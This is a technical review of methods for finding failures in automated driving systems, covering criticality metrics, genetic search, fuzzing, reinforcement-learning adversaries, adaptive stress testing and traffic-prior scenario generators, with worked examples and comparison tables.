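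Some researchers rate generators by the crashes they produce. *CCFM* (2026), a paper on scenario generation, reports the share of runs that end in a collision and the average relative speed at impact, then combines the two into a criticality score. Unlike TTC, this score reflects severity and is based on actual collisions instead of predicted ones. But it ignores near misses, however close, and it rates a full-speed head-on collision highly even if no driver could have avoided it.

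Combining metrics can partly compensate for the weaknesses of each. In an example for urban junctions, Westhofen and colleagues set required acceleration to zero unless the two vehicles are also predicted to cross the same point at nearly the same time. This stops the search from collecting cases where the required acceleration is high but the vehicles are far from a conflict. However, the condition also creates a sudden step in the objective. A scenario just outside it scores the same as an empty road, so nothing in the score guides the optimiser towards the dangerous cases nearby.

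It is probably safer to search with one metric and judge the results with others that have different weaknesses, especially because the ADS may have been trained on the search metric. Cheng and colleagues list TTC as the basis for safety scoring in nuPlan and NAVSIM, two widely used planning benchmarks, and in the training of many recent planners. A planner trained to keep TTC high may still follow another vehicle too closely when both travel at the same speed, and a search for low TTC would not favor the sudden braking that exposes this flaw.

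## Searching scenario parameters for failures

Search-based testing runs concrete versions of a logical scenario and uses their danger scores to decide which to run next. Software engineers have generated test inputs for ordinary programs this way since 1976 (Sartaj, Ali and colleagues, 2025, *Search-Based Software Engineering and AI Foundation Models*).

### One search, step by step

Suppose the logical scenario is a motorway cut-in with three parameters: the gap when the other car enters the lane (10 to 40 metres), how much slower it is than the ego vehicle (0 to 15 m/s) and how hard it then brakes (0 to 3 m/s²). Three numbers define a concrete scenario, so (30, 12, 0) is a car that cuts in 30 metres ahead, travels 12 m/s slower and doesn't brake. The ego vehicle travels at 25 m/s, and its planner takes one second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². The search program has access only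 to the simulator's output, not to the planner.

The fitness function, which scores each run, is the smallest gap between the two cars. The search starts with four scenarios spread across the ranges, A to D, and breeds the others from them:

| Scenario | Origin | Initial gap | Speed difference | Other car's braking | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Initial sample | 35 m | 5 m/s | 0 | 28.4 m |
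| B | Initial sample | 25 m | 8 m/s | 1 m/s² | 10.7 m |
| C | Initial sample | 30 m | 12 m/s | 0 | 9.0 m |
| D | Initial sample | 15 m | 3 m/s | 2 m/s² | 8.9 m |
| E | Crossover of C and D | 30 m | 12 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0.7 m |
| F | Crossover of C and D | 15 m | 3 m/s | 0 | 11.4 m |
| G | Mutation of E | 28 m | 12 m/s | 2 m/s² | Collision |

None of the first four runs ends in a crash. The search discards A and B, which left the most room between the cars, and keeps C and D as parents. Crossover mixes their parameters. E combines the gap and speed of C with the braking of D, and F gets the remaining values. E is a near miss. F is less dangerous than either parent, so the search drops it. Mutation then makes a small random change to E, shortening the gap by 2 metres, and the cars collide at a closing speed of 4 m/s. The program repeats these steps until it runs out of time.

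G is a useful failure because a planner that began braking 0.2 seconds earlier would have kept the cars more than 2 metres apart. If it kept running, the same search would also find unavoidable crashes, which testers have to remove with a separate check.

A pass-or-fail rule, called the oracle, determines whether a run counts as a failure. The oracle alone would be a poor guide for the search. A, B, C and D all passed, so the program would have had no basis for preferring C and D to A.

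In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran searches of this kind on Autoware Mini, a compact version of Autoware. Their cut-in scenario had four parameters, including the ego vehicle's target speed and the duration of the lane change, and the search evolved 15 scenarios at a time for 2.5 hours. Simulation takes up most of that time. A run with simulated sensors and detailed physics lasted between tens of seconds and several minutes. Sartaj and colleagues point out that at a minute per run, a search can test only 1,440 candidates a day, unless it has enough hardware to run several at once.

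### Several objectives and cheaper simulations

In the worked example, C and D have nearly the same smallest gap, but the ego vehicle closes on the other car at up to 12 m/s in C and only 5 m/s in D. A multi-objective search treats smallest gap and closing speed as separate measures instead of adding them together. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as dangerous on every measure and more dangerous on at least one. C dominates A and B, but neither C nor D dominates the other, so the search keeps both. NSGA-II, a popular algorithm of this type, ranks scenarios by dominance and breaks ties in favour of those with few close neighbours.

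Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues combined this kind of search with neural networks in a 2016 paper on testing driver assistance systems. Such a network can act as a surrogate, a faster substitute for the simulator, like the regression model in the left-turn example. The search can then try thousands of candidates on the surrogate and simulate only the most promising. Bayesian optimisation adds an estimate of the surrogate's uncertainty, so the search also simulates candidates whose predicted results are uncertain. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) uses it to look for several separate critical zones within one system's operating conditions.

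A surrogate is hard to make accurate because it has to imitate the whole chain of perception, planning and traffic. Shortening the gap by 2 metres turned E from a near miss into a crash, and a model that smooths over such abrupt changes will steer the search away from them. Sorokin and colleagues therefore use a classifier for the simpler task of estimating whether a fast, simplified simulator would give the same pass-or-fail result as the detailed one. If it probably would, the scenario runs in the fast simulator. Otherwise, it runs in the detailed one.

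They tested this on Autoware Mini and on FrenetiX, an open-source motion planner, with six runs per configuration. The method found 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, and 1.6 times as many as a surrogate-assisted search. All the failures were confirmed in the detailed simulator. Picking the simulator at random did worse, so the prediction contributes to the gain. But the tester first has to run a training set in both simulators, and would probably have to repeat this after a large change to the ADS.

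### Fuzzing a planner

Fuzzing comes from software security, where testers feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it fails. AV-Fuzzer (2020) applied fuzzing to driving, using a genetic algorithm to alter the manoeuvres of surrounding vehicles. DriveFuzz (2022) varied more inputs and counted more kinds of failure. According to *Bug2Scenario* (2026), a DriveFuzz scenario consists of a map, a trip, other road users, puddles and weather, and the ego vehicle can fail by crashing, running a red light, leaving its lane or getting stuck. BehAVExplor (2023) uses the ego vehicle's behaviour to guide the fuzzing, on the theory that new behaviour may lead to new kinds of violation.

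All of these treat the ADS as a black box. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead began with the source code of Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source ADS. Apollo's planner sorts driving into 14 types of scene, such as following a lane or turning left at traffic lights. The code allows 80 transitions between them (counting staying in the same scene), of which Kim and colleagues could test 30. They combined these 30 with 32 behaviours of one other vehicle, such as cutting in from the left while slowing down, to make 712 starting scenarios. A genetic algorithm then varied the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed. Its fitness function combined the average distance between the vehicles with how far the ego vehicle strayed from the centre and direction of its lane.

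In 20,635 tests, Apollo failed 520 times. A search for collisions alone would have missed at least 407 of these failures, in which the car got stuck, did not reach its destination, or failed to carry out an emergency stop or pull-over.

Kim and colleagues sorted the 520 failures into 156 cases and traced these by hand to 15 root causes, 14 of them previously unknown. One cause was that Apollo allowed a lane change only if the lane centres were within 3.8 metres of each other. On one road they were 3.88 metres apart, so the car never reached its destination. Another cause led to a crash with a stationary vehicle. Apollo detected the vehicle reliably from about 20 metres, which should have been enough to stop, but the software that smooths the path for comfort prevented full braking. When Kim and colleagues patched four of the causes, the corresponding failures disappeared, which is good evidence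 that those diagnoses were right.

### Testing a system against copies of itself

DoppelTest (2023) runs the ADS under test in every car, whereas SafePlanner scripts the other vehicle. If two copies of Apollo collide from reasonable starting positions, the collision can't be attributed to reckless scripted driving, a common excuse for failures.

*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor called EVITA. Its search varies the cars' starting positions, speeds and destinations, and the timing of the traffic lights. The search maximizes the number of interactions, favors interactions unlike those in earlier scenarios, and minimizes the number of cars so that failures are easier to debug. EVITA counts an interaction when a car changes its planned path, probably because of a nearby car, light or sign.

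On FrenetiX, with three hours per search and ten repeats, EVITA found significantly more kinds of collision than DoppelTest on all five road networks. The Apollo tests used a street block in Sunnyvale, California, with two to five cars. EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 kinds there, and DoppelTest found 30 of 4 kinds. The Apollo budget was probably 12 hours of computing. The paper lists 24 hours in its settings but 12 in its results section, and 12 matches the reported 470 to 570 scenarios at 76 to 92 seconds each.

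Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The FrenetiX results fit this explanation, but on Apollo, DoppelTest produced a slightly wider variety of interactions than EVITA and still found far fewer kinds of collision. This may be partly because DoppelTest uses the violations themselves as its objectives, which Cavaleri and colleagues note can lead it to find the same fault repeatedly.

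### Many failures, few causes

All searches produce redundant failures to some extent, because they generate new scenarios from ones that scored well before. In the cut-in example, once G has crashed, shortening the gap by another centimetre causes another crash, from which the tester learns nothing. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Schütt, Otten and Sax, 2023) notes that exploring a single logical scenario often yields similar or redundant cases, and proposes grouping them and keeping representatives.

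*From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the variety of collisions that search methods found on Apollo 7.0, with two other vehicles on a straight road and 1,600 search steps per run. AV-Fuzzer found 302 collisions on average, but of only 5 types. MOSAT, a 2022 method that mutates whole patterns of manoeuvres, found 266 collisions of 9 types. AV-Fuzzer scores scenarios by the distance between cars, so it kept choosing parent scenarios in which the cars were already close, and these were mostly variants of one encounter.

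Chen and colleagues' own method first evolves scenarios with many conflicts, in which two vehicles reach the same place within three seconds of each other, and only then tries to turn those conflicts into collisions. It produced 310 collisions of 11 types. That is only slightly more collisions than AV-Fuzzer produced, but more than twice as many types.

Other searches reward variety directly. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tests driving models with MAP-Elites, which divides possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best scenario in each cell. The search therefore keeps a mild failure if its cell was empty, even when it has found more severe failures in other cells.

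Counts of distinct failures are hard to compare because researchers define "distinct" differently. *scenoRITA* (2021) groups collisions by eight features at the moment of impact. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) groups failures by their sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, which reduces roughly 200 failures per system to about 12 patterns. EVITA defines 968 kinds of collision, each a combination of impact point, speed and angle. One planning fault can cause impacts at 9 and 11 km/h, which count as two kinds, and unrelated faults can cause collisions of the same kind. Counting root causes is most useful because it shows engineers how many things need fixing, but Kim and colleagues had to do a lot of manual work to find them.

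Near copies of a known failure could help an engineer check that a repair works beyond the original case. *Bug2Scenario* deliberately generates variants that preserve the failure's cause.

### More road users and the comparison with random search

Testers can try every combination of parameter values instead of searching, but only in very small spaces. The FrenetiX scenario that Sorokin and colleagues used has 11 parameters. Trying just five values of each would take 5¹¹ runs, or about 93 years at a minute per run.

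Each added road user multiplies the number of possible scenarios. In *From Particles to Perils*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a map with 372 starting points in the simulator CARLA. The ego vehicle and five others can be placed on it in 372 × 371 × 370 × 369 × 368 × 367 ways, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁵, not counting differences in speed or manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues argue that failures in such large spaces lie in separate clusters, and that genetic algorithms tend to settle in a few of them.

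Their alternative starts by generating random arrangements and picking the one least like any already tested. It then adjusts the positions of selected road users around the ego vehicle. If xᵢ is the relative position and heading of one of N such road users, the method moves it in the direction:

φ(xᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ [ k(xⱼ, xᵢ) τ∇h(xⱼ) + β∇k(xⱼ, xᵢ) ]

Here h is the danger predicted by a model trained on earlier runs, and k is close to 1 for near neighbours and falls towards 0 with distance. The term with h pulls road users towards more dangerous positions, and the other pushes neighbours apart so they don't all gather in one spot. The constants τ and β set the strength of each effect.

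Liang and colleagues tested this on Apollo 8.0 with 20 other road users, using 400 runs per map and four repeats. For comparison, they also chose starting positions with a genetic algorithm and at random, with the same method steering the road users once a run began. Averaged over four maps, Apollo crashed or broke one of three other rules in 22.8% of runs with the new method, 20.2% with the genetic algorithm and 19.9% with random positions. The genetic algorithm was thus only slightly better than random choice. When a fifth of random scenes already end in a violation, a search has little room to improve on them, at least in the number of failures.

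In a separate nine-hour comparison, SafePlanner found 10 distinct bugs, while random search found 4, none of them after the third hour. When Kim and colleagues removed either the genetic algorithm or the scenarios derived from Apollo's code, SafePlanner found about 7. Knowledge of the planner's structure thus seems to have helped about as much as the genetic algorithm did. They report no repeats of this comparison, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

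| Study | System | Budget | Failures | Distinct failures | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Apollo 7.0 | 20,635 tests | 520 | 15 root causes | 4 bugs against 10, in nine hours |
| Cavaleri and colleagues | Apollo, 2 to 5 copies | Probably 12 hours | 53 collisions | 14 kinds of impact | No comparison |
| Chen and colleagues | Apollo 7.0 | 1,600 steps | 310 collisions | 11 types of encounter | Random mutations only: 123 collisions of 4 types |
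| Liang and colleagues | Apollo 8.0 | 400 runs per map | 22.8% of runs | No count of types | Random starting positions: 19.9% of runs |

Researchers often treat random search as a formality. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) includes it as a "sanity check", and *EpiTESTER* (2023) drops it from the main experiment after outperforming it in a pilot. Even when a study includes random search, differences in setup can make the comparison unfair. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), a replication study, found an initially undocumented switch in the original code that changed how the program detected collisions. Random search was meant to use the simulator's collision sensors, but by default the program inferred collisions from the distances between objects. A fair comparison needs the same oracle, budget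 and starting scenarios for every method. *Drivora* (2026), which connects 12 driving systems to one testing framework, should make this easier, but it leaves a broad comparison of testing methods to future work.

Search is most likely to be worth using when failures are rare and the fitness function rises gradually as scenarios get closer to failure. When random scenarios often cause failures, testers would do better to focus on telling those failures apart.

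### When a search finds nothing

A search that stops finding new failures may not have found them all. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, AV-Fuzzer found its last new type of collision after about 700 steps on average, although the other methods showed that many more types existed. One run of their own method found three new types around step 1,200, which a tester who stopped at step 1,000 would have missed.

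The scenarios also limit what a search can find. SafePlanner's tests exercised 63% of the decision branches in Apollo's planner, excluding code that Kim and colleagues considered beyond the scope of their tests. The code for creeping forward before a right turn at traffic lights never ran, because the ego vehicle's settings always made it go too fast. The search also could not have produced a head-on conflict, because the only other vehicle travelled in the same direction as the ego vehicle.

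Random sampling allows the same kind of statistical bound as crash-free road miles. If a tester draws 1,000 scenarios independently and evenly from the parameter ranges and none fails, then with 95% confidence, failures occupy less than about 0.3% of the parameter space, though they may make up a larger share of real traffic. A guided search doesn't provide this bound, because each scenario depends on the results of earlier ones.

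*A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) warns against comparing two systems by the number of failures a search finds in each. The search algorithm may be better at finding failures in one system than in the other, so the system with fewer known failures is not necessarily safer.

Most parameter searches also fix the other car's manoeuvre before the run begins. Some failures depend on how that car responds to the ego vehicle, for example when its driver speeds up to close a gap just as the ego vehicle moves into it. The search finds these failures only if the scripted timing happens to be right.

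## Training other road users to cause collisions

Testers can reproduce a driver who reacts to the ego vehicle, such as one who speeds up to close a gap, by training the other car instead of scripting it. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that bring higher rewards. Here the agent drives the other car, the adversary, and is rewarded for putting the ego vehicle in danger.

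### The adversary as a learner

The 2020 lane-change study by Chen and colleagues is a simple example. The ego vehicle has 300 metres and 30 seconds to move one lane to the left. A single agent drives the three cars around it, one ahead and two in the target lane. Each attempt at the lane change is an episode.

At every time step, the agent receives the state as nine numbers: the distance and speed of each of its three cars, and the ego vehicle's speed, heading and position across the road. It outputs an action, which consists of one number for each car between −1 (full braking) and +1 (full throttle). The simulator then moves all four vehicles and returns a new state and a reward. The agent's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, is a small neural network. Training adjusts this network to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later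 rewards counting slightly less.

The ego vehicle's planner does not learn during the test, so the agent can treat it as part of the environment, like the road. This turns what is strictly a two-player game into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, and the agent needs no access to the planner's code.

Choosing the reward is the hard part. As in a parameter search, a pass-or-fail result gives too little guidance, so designers add a smaller reward at every step, but this can train the wrong behavior. The replication study *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* rewarded the agent with the inverse of its distance from the ego vehicle at each step and a million for a collision. On two of three routes, an agent with a neural network caused about twice as many collisions as random actions did. On the third it caused fewer than random actions did, because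 it had learned to stay close to the ego vehicle without hitting it. An older type of agent, which stores its experience in a table with a row for each state, did no better than random actions on any route. The state had 19 variables, mostly continuous, so this agent hardly ever met the same state twice.

### Reacting instead of following a script

Suppose a search has found a dangerous path for a car in the next lane. The car changes lane after 4 seconds, when it is expected to be 5 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle slows by 2 m/s after the first second, it will be 6 metres further back by then, and the car will cut in 11 metres ahead instead. A trained policy would observe the growing gap and could slow the car down too.

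Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, add that a path must be optimised again for each new scenario. A trained policy can start from new positions immediately, but training takes time. Theirs needed 200,000 simulator steps for each type of scenario.

Fixed paths have the advantage that every software release faces exactly the same manoeuvre. If a new release crashes less often against a reactive adversary, the planner may have improved, or the adversary's tactics may only be less suited to the new release.

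### Adaptive stress testing

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) developed the best-known version of this approach for aircraft and used it to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps pilots avoid other aircraft. They point out that a tester can almost always produce some failure, for example by making an oncoming car swerve across the road at the last moment, so their method looks for the most likely failure.

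At each step the agent chooses a disturbance x, such as the other car's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading. A probability model p(x | s) gives the likelihood of each disturbance in the current state s. The aim is to maximise the likelihood of the whole run, which is the product of these values, on condition that the run ends in a failure. The reward is:

- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a failure
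- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the distance by which it missed
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step

The miss distance gives the agent something to improve before it has found any failure. The third term works because adding log-likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods. Later rewards can't be discounted, because that would break the equivalence.

In cut-in C from the parameter search, a car enters the lane 30 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and 12 m/s slower. The ego vehicle takes one second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². The agent now chooses how hard the other car brakes in each of three seconds. If ordinary drivers' braking follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1 m/s², each second contributes −0.92 − x²/2 to the log-likelihood, where x is the braking in that second in m/s².

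| Braking in each second (m/s²) | Outcome | Log-likelihood | Return if R_E = 0 | Return if R_E = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Misses by 9.0 m | −2.8 | −11.8 | −11.8 |
| 2, 1, 0 | Misses by 3.4 m | −5.3 | −8.7 | −8.7 |
| 3, 2, 0 | Collision at 3.0 m/s | −9.3 | −9.3 | 90.7 |
| 5, 0, 0 | Collision at 6.4 m/s | −15.3 | −15.3 | 84.7 |

The crash in which the car spreads its braking over two seconds earns a higher return than the one in which it brakes hard once, and is e⁶, or about 400, times as likely. The harder impact in the second crash makes no difference, because Lee and colleagues do not grade failures by severity. The size of the bonus also matters, because without a bonus the run with the highest return in the table is a near miss.

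Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to driving in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. In their test, a car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour, and the agent controls one or two pedestrians and the errors in the car's measurements of them. They compared a neural-network policy with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching tree of action sequences and spends most of its simulations on the promising branches. The network found more probable collisions than tree search did in all three starting layouts. It needed less than 1% as many simulator steps in two of them (for example, 800,000 versus 491 million), but the difference was much smaller in the easiest layout (800,000 versus 1.85 million).

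That easiest layout exposed a fault in the car's driving model, which ignored anyone who had not yet stepped onto the road. A pedestrian walking straight across at an ordinary pace was enough to cause a collision. In the other two layouts, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian and concluded that the collisions revealed nothing for the car's designer to fix. They suggested searching only for collisions that are the car's responsibility, which would require a formal rule for assigning blame.

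Their reward also replaced the log-likelihood with −log(1 + M), where M measures how far an action is from the expected one. In the braking example, M is the size of the braking. The single hard stab gets −1.8 and the spread-out braking gets −2.5, so the crash that is 400 times less likely scores higher. This happens because the formula penalises one extreme action less than two moderate ones. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) recommends a term proportional to the log-probability, which avoids the problem.

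Even with the right formula, the result depends on the probability model. The crosswalk model assumes that pedestrians hold their course on average, whatever the car does, so it treats stepping back from an approaching car as unusual. The likelihood of the most likely failure is also not a crash rate, because thousands of slightly less likely failures may together be far more likely than that one.

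Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs two systems in parallel and rewards failures that occur in only one of them. An engineer could use it to look for encounters that a new software release handles worse than the old one.

### What the adversaries of 2020 learned

Chen and colleagues tested two planners, one that followed written rules about acceptable gaps and one trained by reinforcement learning. Both completed more than 99% of their lane changes in ordinary simulated traffic. Against trained adversaries, the learned planner, which had a 99.2% success rate in ordinary traffic, had a 90.6% crash rate. The rule-based planner avoided most crashes but completed only 7.1% of its lane changes, because the other cars boxed it in.

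The adversaries' reward explains both results. Apart from a penalty for breaking traffic rules, it was the ego vehicle's reward with the sign reversed, so the adversaries lost 100 if the lane change succeeded and gained 50 if there was a collision. They could therefore avoid losing 100 by boxing the ego vehicle in, even without causing a collision.

In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, Cho and Behl (2020) trained an agent that could set another car's position and speed, the time of day, and the amount of rain, fog and wetness. The ego vehicle ran Apollo. The agent received a reward of 100 for a collision and the inverse of the time to collision at every other step. It learned to set the fog to maximum, and Apollo stopped driving because it could no longer read the traffic light. Cho and Behl considered this a logical response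 but noted that stopping suddenly could lead to a collision with other traffic.

They then restricted the agent to choosing the other car's speed along a fixed route. This time the agent let Apollo come up behind the car and then reversed into it, which was possible only because they had allowed negative speeds. Both results show how readily an agent exploits behavior its designer hasn't ruled out. They reveal little about how Apollo's planner handled ordinary traffic, and Baidu has long since replaced the software that was tested.

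### Keeping the adversary from ramming

To discourage the ramming they had warned about, Chen and colleagues added a penalty of 50β for breaking traffic rules. With β at 0.1, the adversary still received 45 for an illegal collision (a reward of 50 minus a penalty of 5), and the car behind learned to accelerate suddenly into the ego vehicle. With β at 1, the penalty cancelled the reward. Crash rates fell as β rose, although the 90.6% figure for the learned planner comes from tests with β at 1.

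*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the adversary a reward of 1 if only the ego vehicle crashes, 0.5 if the two hit each other and −1 if only the adversary crashes. The adversary therefore earns the most by forcing the ego vehicle to hit something else. If it can always ram the ego vehicle instead, and a failed attempt to force such a crash earns nothing, then forcing the crash has a higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than half the time.

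In *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance*, Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill (2024) instead penalise every collision and reward the adversary for getting close to the ego vehicle without touching it. In their car-following test, the reward is highest at a distance of 0.25 metres and falls to zero at 20 metres. They reason that a safer planner lets the adversary behave more aggressively without a crash, so the adversary's aggressiveness can serve as a safety score for the planner.

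They tried this on two versions of a simple car-following model, one with a minimum spacing of 10 metres and the other with 20. They trained three adversaries against each version and ran 200 scenarios with each adversary, none of which produced a collision. As they expected, the adversaries facing the more cautious version braked harder. That is encouraging, but the versions differed in only one setting, and it was obvious beforehand which was safer. Ranking two complex planners with different weaknesses would be a much harder test.

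*SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2024) restricts the adversary's movements as well as its reward. Given a recorded traffic scene, a prediction model proposes 32 paths that one of the cars, the adversary, might take over the next eight seconds. A neural network then scores each path against the ego vehicle's last five runs. It estimates how close the two cars would come to a collision and how much the ego vehicle would have to change its behaviour, so a path that forces the ego vehicle to swerve can score well without a crash. The adversary follows the highest-scoring path until shortly before the riskiest moment.

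At that point it switches to a policy that reacts to the ego vehicle by choosing among skills, which are driving sequences lasting about a second, such as braking hard or cutting someone off. The policy favours skills that led to crashes or near misses in demonstrations. The demonstrations came from a rule-based driver model in a simulator, although Stoler and colleagues call the skills human-like.

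SEAL was compared with two earlier generators, CAT and GOOSE, whose adversaries follow fixed paths. CAT chooses from the same 32 paths based on their overlap with the ego vehicle's recent runs, and GOOSE bends the adversary's recorded path.

| | GOOSE | CAT | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the ego vehicle completed | 43.0% | 29.6% | 31.9% |
| Average collision speed | 4.7 m/s | 4.1 m/s | 3.0 m/s |
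| Head-on collisions above 5 m/s | 11.7% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Difference from recorded driving (lower is better) | 0.401 | 0.167 | 0.108 |

SEAL's scenarios were slightly easier to survive than CAT's, but its adversaries drove more like the cars in the recordings. In one scene, the CAT adversary stopped and turned directly into the ego vehicle, whereas the SEAL adversary slowed down, let the ego vehicle catch up and moved away at the last moment.

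Even an adversary that moves realistically can also leave the ego vehicle no way to avoid a collision. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) warns that training on unsolvable scenarios makes a driving system worse in normal traffic. *SaFeR* (2026) tries to prevent such scenarios by limiting the adversary to behaviour that, according to a learned estimate, still lets the ego vehicle avoid a collision.

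### Repeating one attack

Like parameter searches, trained adversaries tend to find the same kinds of failure repeatedly. In the replication study, the neural-network agent caused many of its collisions by driving the car in front into a roadside obstacle, which left the car's rear sticking out into the ego vehicle's lane. The ADS did not steer around a stopped car that was partly in its lane. Adaptive stress testing is similarly narrow, because after finding one failure it searches only for more likely ones.

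Chen and colleagues trained 100 adversaries against each planner, giving each adversary a different random starting point. They turned off exploration, the random variation that normally helps an agent escape a mediocre strategy, so that each adversary would settle on the first attack it found. They then grouped the adversaries by the traffic situations they produced. The adversaries' scores levelled off at different values, which fits the idea that they had learned different attacks. However, the situations covered a much narrower range than ordinary traffic, and every new planner would need another 100 training runs.

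Guo and colleagues use a method that takes less compute, giving the adversary a small bonus during training for varying its choices. This encourages a single agent to try more actions, but doesn't guarantee that it will learn more than one kind of attack.

### Fitting one planner too closely

An adversary adapts to the planner it trains against. This helps find faults in that planner, but it makes comparisons with other planners unfair. Guo and colleagues therefore choose the ego vehicle's planner at random for each training episode.

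Their adversary can only slow down, hold its speed or speed up. A setting α, between 0 and π/2, controls how aggressive it is. The reward for hindering the ego vehicle has a weight of sin α, and the reward for making normal progress has a weight of cos α. A collision costs the adversary 1 when α is 3π/20 or less, and earns it 1 above that. They tested five levels of aggression against three planners, and these are the shares of runs that ended in a collision:

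| Level of aggression | Rule-based planner | Learned planner | Learned planner with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 3 | 28% | 44% | 32% |
| 4 | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 98% | 96% | 98% |

These are among the highest collision rates that any trained adversary has produced, but the top two levels are of little use for comparing planners because almost every run ends in a crash. The lower levels are more informative. Against the mildest adversary, the planner with memory crashed in 30% of runs, while the other two hardly crashed. The change between levels 2 and 3 is probably due in part to the collision reward, which switches from −1 to +1. The level 3 figures are also uncertain, because a separate comparison at that level gives a collision rate of 96%, instead of 44%, against a learned planner of the same type.

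The high rates against all three planners suggest that the adversary did not depend on the quirks of any one of them. They do not show whether it would do as well against a planner it was not trained against, which matters more for anyone who wants to use it as a standard test.

If the planner is still learning, the adversary has to be updated as the planner changes. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) updates the adversary and the ego vehicle's planner in turn. It reduces the computation needed for simulation by scoring possible attacks against stored examples of the ego vehicle's recent driving.

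The planner can then overfit to its adversary, so a good score against that adversary is weak evidence of safer driving. Stoler and colleagues checked for this by testing each trained ego vehicle against all three generators and in unmodified recordings. On 100 difficult recorded scenes, the ego vehicle trained with SEAL succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 28% for one trained without an adversary, 24% for CAT and 19% for GOOSE. Training against CAT or GOOSE, the two cruder adversaries, seems to have been worse than training against none. But all of these ego vehicles were poor drivers. Replaying the human driver's path succeeded in 97% of the same scenes. SEAL's gain may not carry over to an ADS that already handles most of these scenes.

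## Adversaries drawn from models of recorded traffic

A designer who relies on penalties has to anticipate every absurd manoeuvre an adversary might learn, and it is easy to miss one, as the car that reversed into Apollo shows. A traffic prior leaves the designer fewer to anticipate. It is a model learned from recorded traffic that assigns a probability to each way a road user might behave in a given scene. Recorded cars almost never reverse along a main road, so the prior gives that manoeuvre a very low probability and the designer does not have to write a penalty for it.

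### Danger against likelihood

Most generators that use a traffic prior minimise some version of this objective:

J(τ) = C(τ) − w log p(τ | scene)

τ is the adversary's path, and C is an adversarial cost that falls as the encounter becomes more dangerous. The prior supplies p, the probability of the path, and w sets how heavily unlikely behaviour counts against it. Adaptive stress testing also adds up log-likelihoods, but it uses a simple assumed distribution instead of one learned from recordings.

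Suppose a car in the next lane has four possible behaviours, and C is the smallest gap to the ego vehicle in metres. The last four columns give J at different weights:

| Behaviour | Probability | Smallest gap | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 2 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 90% | 12 m | 12.0 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 13.1 |
| Ordinary cut-in | 10% | 6 m | 6.0 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 29.0 |
| Tight cut-in | 0.1% | 1 m | 1.0 | 4.5 | 14.8 | 70.1 |
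| Swerves into the ego vehicle | 0.0001% | 0 m | 0.0 | 6.9 | 27.6 | 138.2 |

With no weight on likelihood, the generator selects the swerve, which repeats the ramming problem. It selects the tight cut-in at a weight of 0.5, the ordinary cut-in at 2, and the car that stays in its lane at 10, which tests nothing. The formula gives no reason to prefer 0.5 or 2, because metres and log-probabilities have no common scale.

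Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, let the tester choose the balance after training. They fine-tuned two copies of a path-prediction model, one to favour danger and one to favour realism, and then blended the parameters of the two networks:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_real + λθ_adv

Changing λ gives a milder or more aggressive adversary without another round of training. They tested the generator, called SAGE, on recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, first with an ego vehicle that replayed its recorded path and then with a planner trained by reinforcement learning:

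| Weight on danger | Collisions, replayed ego vehicle | Collisions, learned planner | Penalty for unnatural behaviour, replayed ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 11% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 14% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 76% | 28% | 1.43 |

Raising the weight on danger from 0 to 0.5 tripled the collisions with the replayed ego vehicle but hardly changed those with the learned planner, which could brake. Testing only on recordings therefore makes a mild adversary look much more dangerous than it is. Some collisions happened even at a weight of 0, so not every crash in the lower rows results from an attack.

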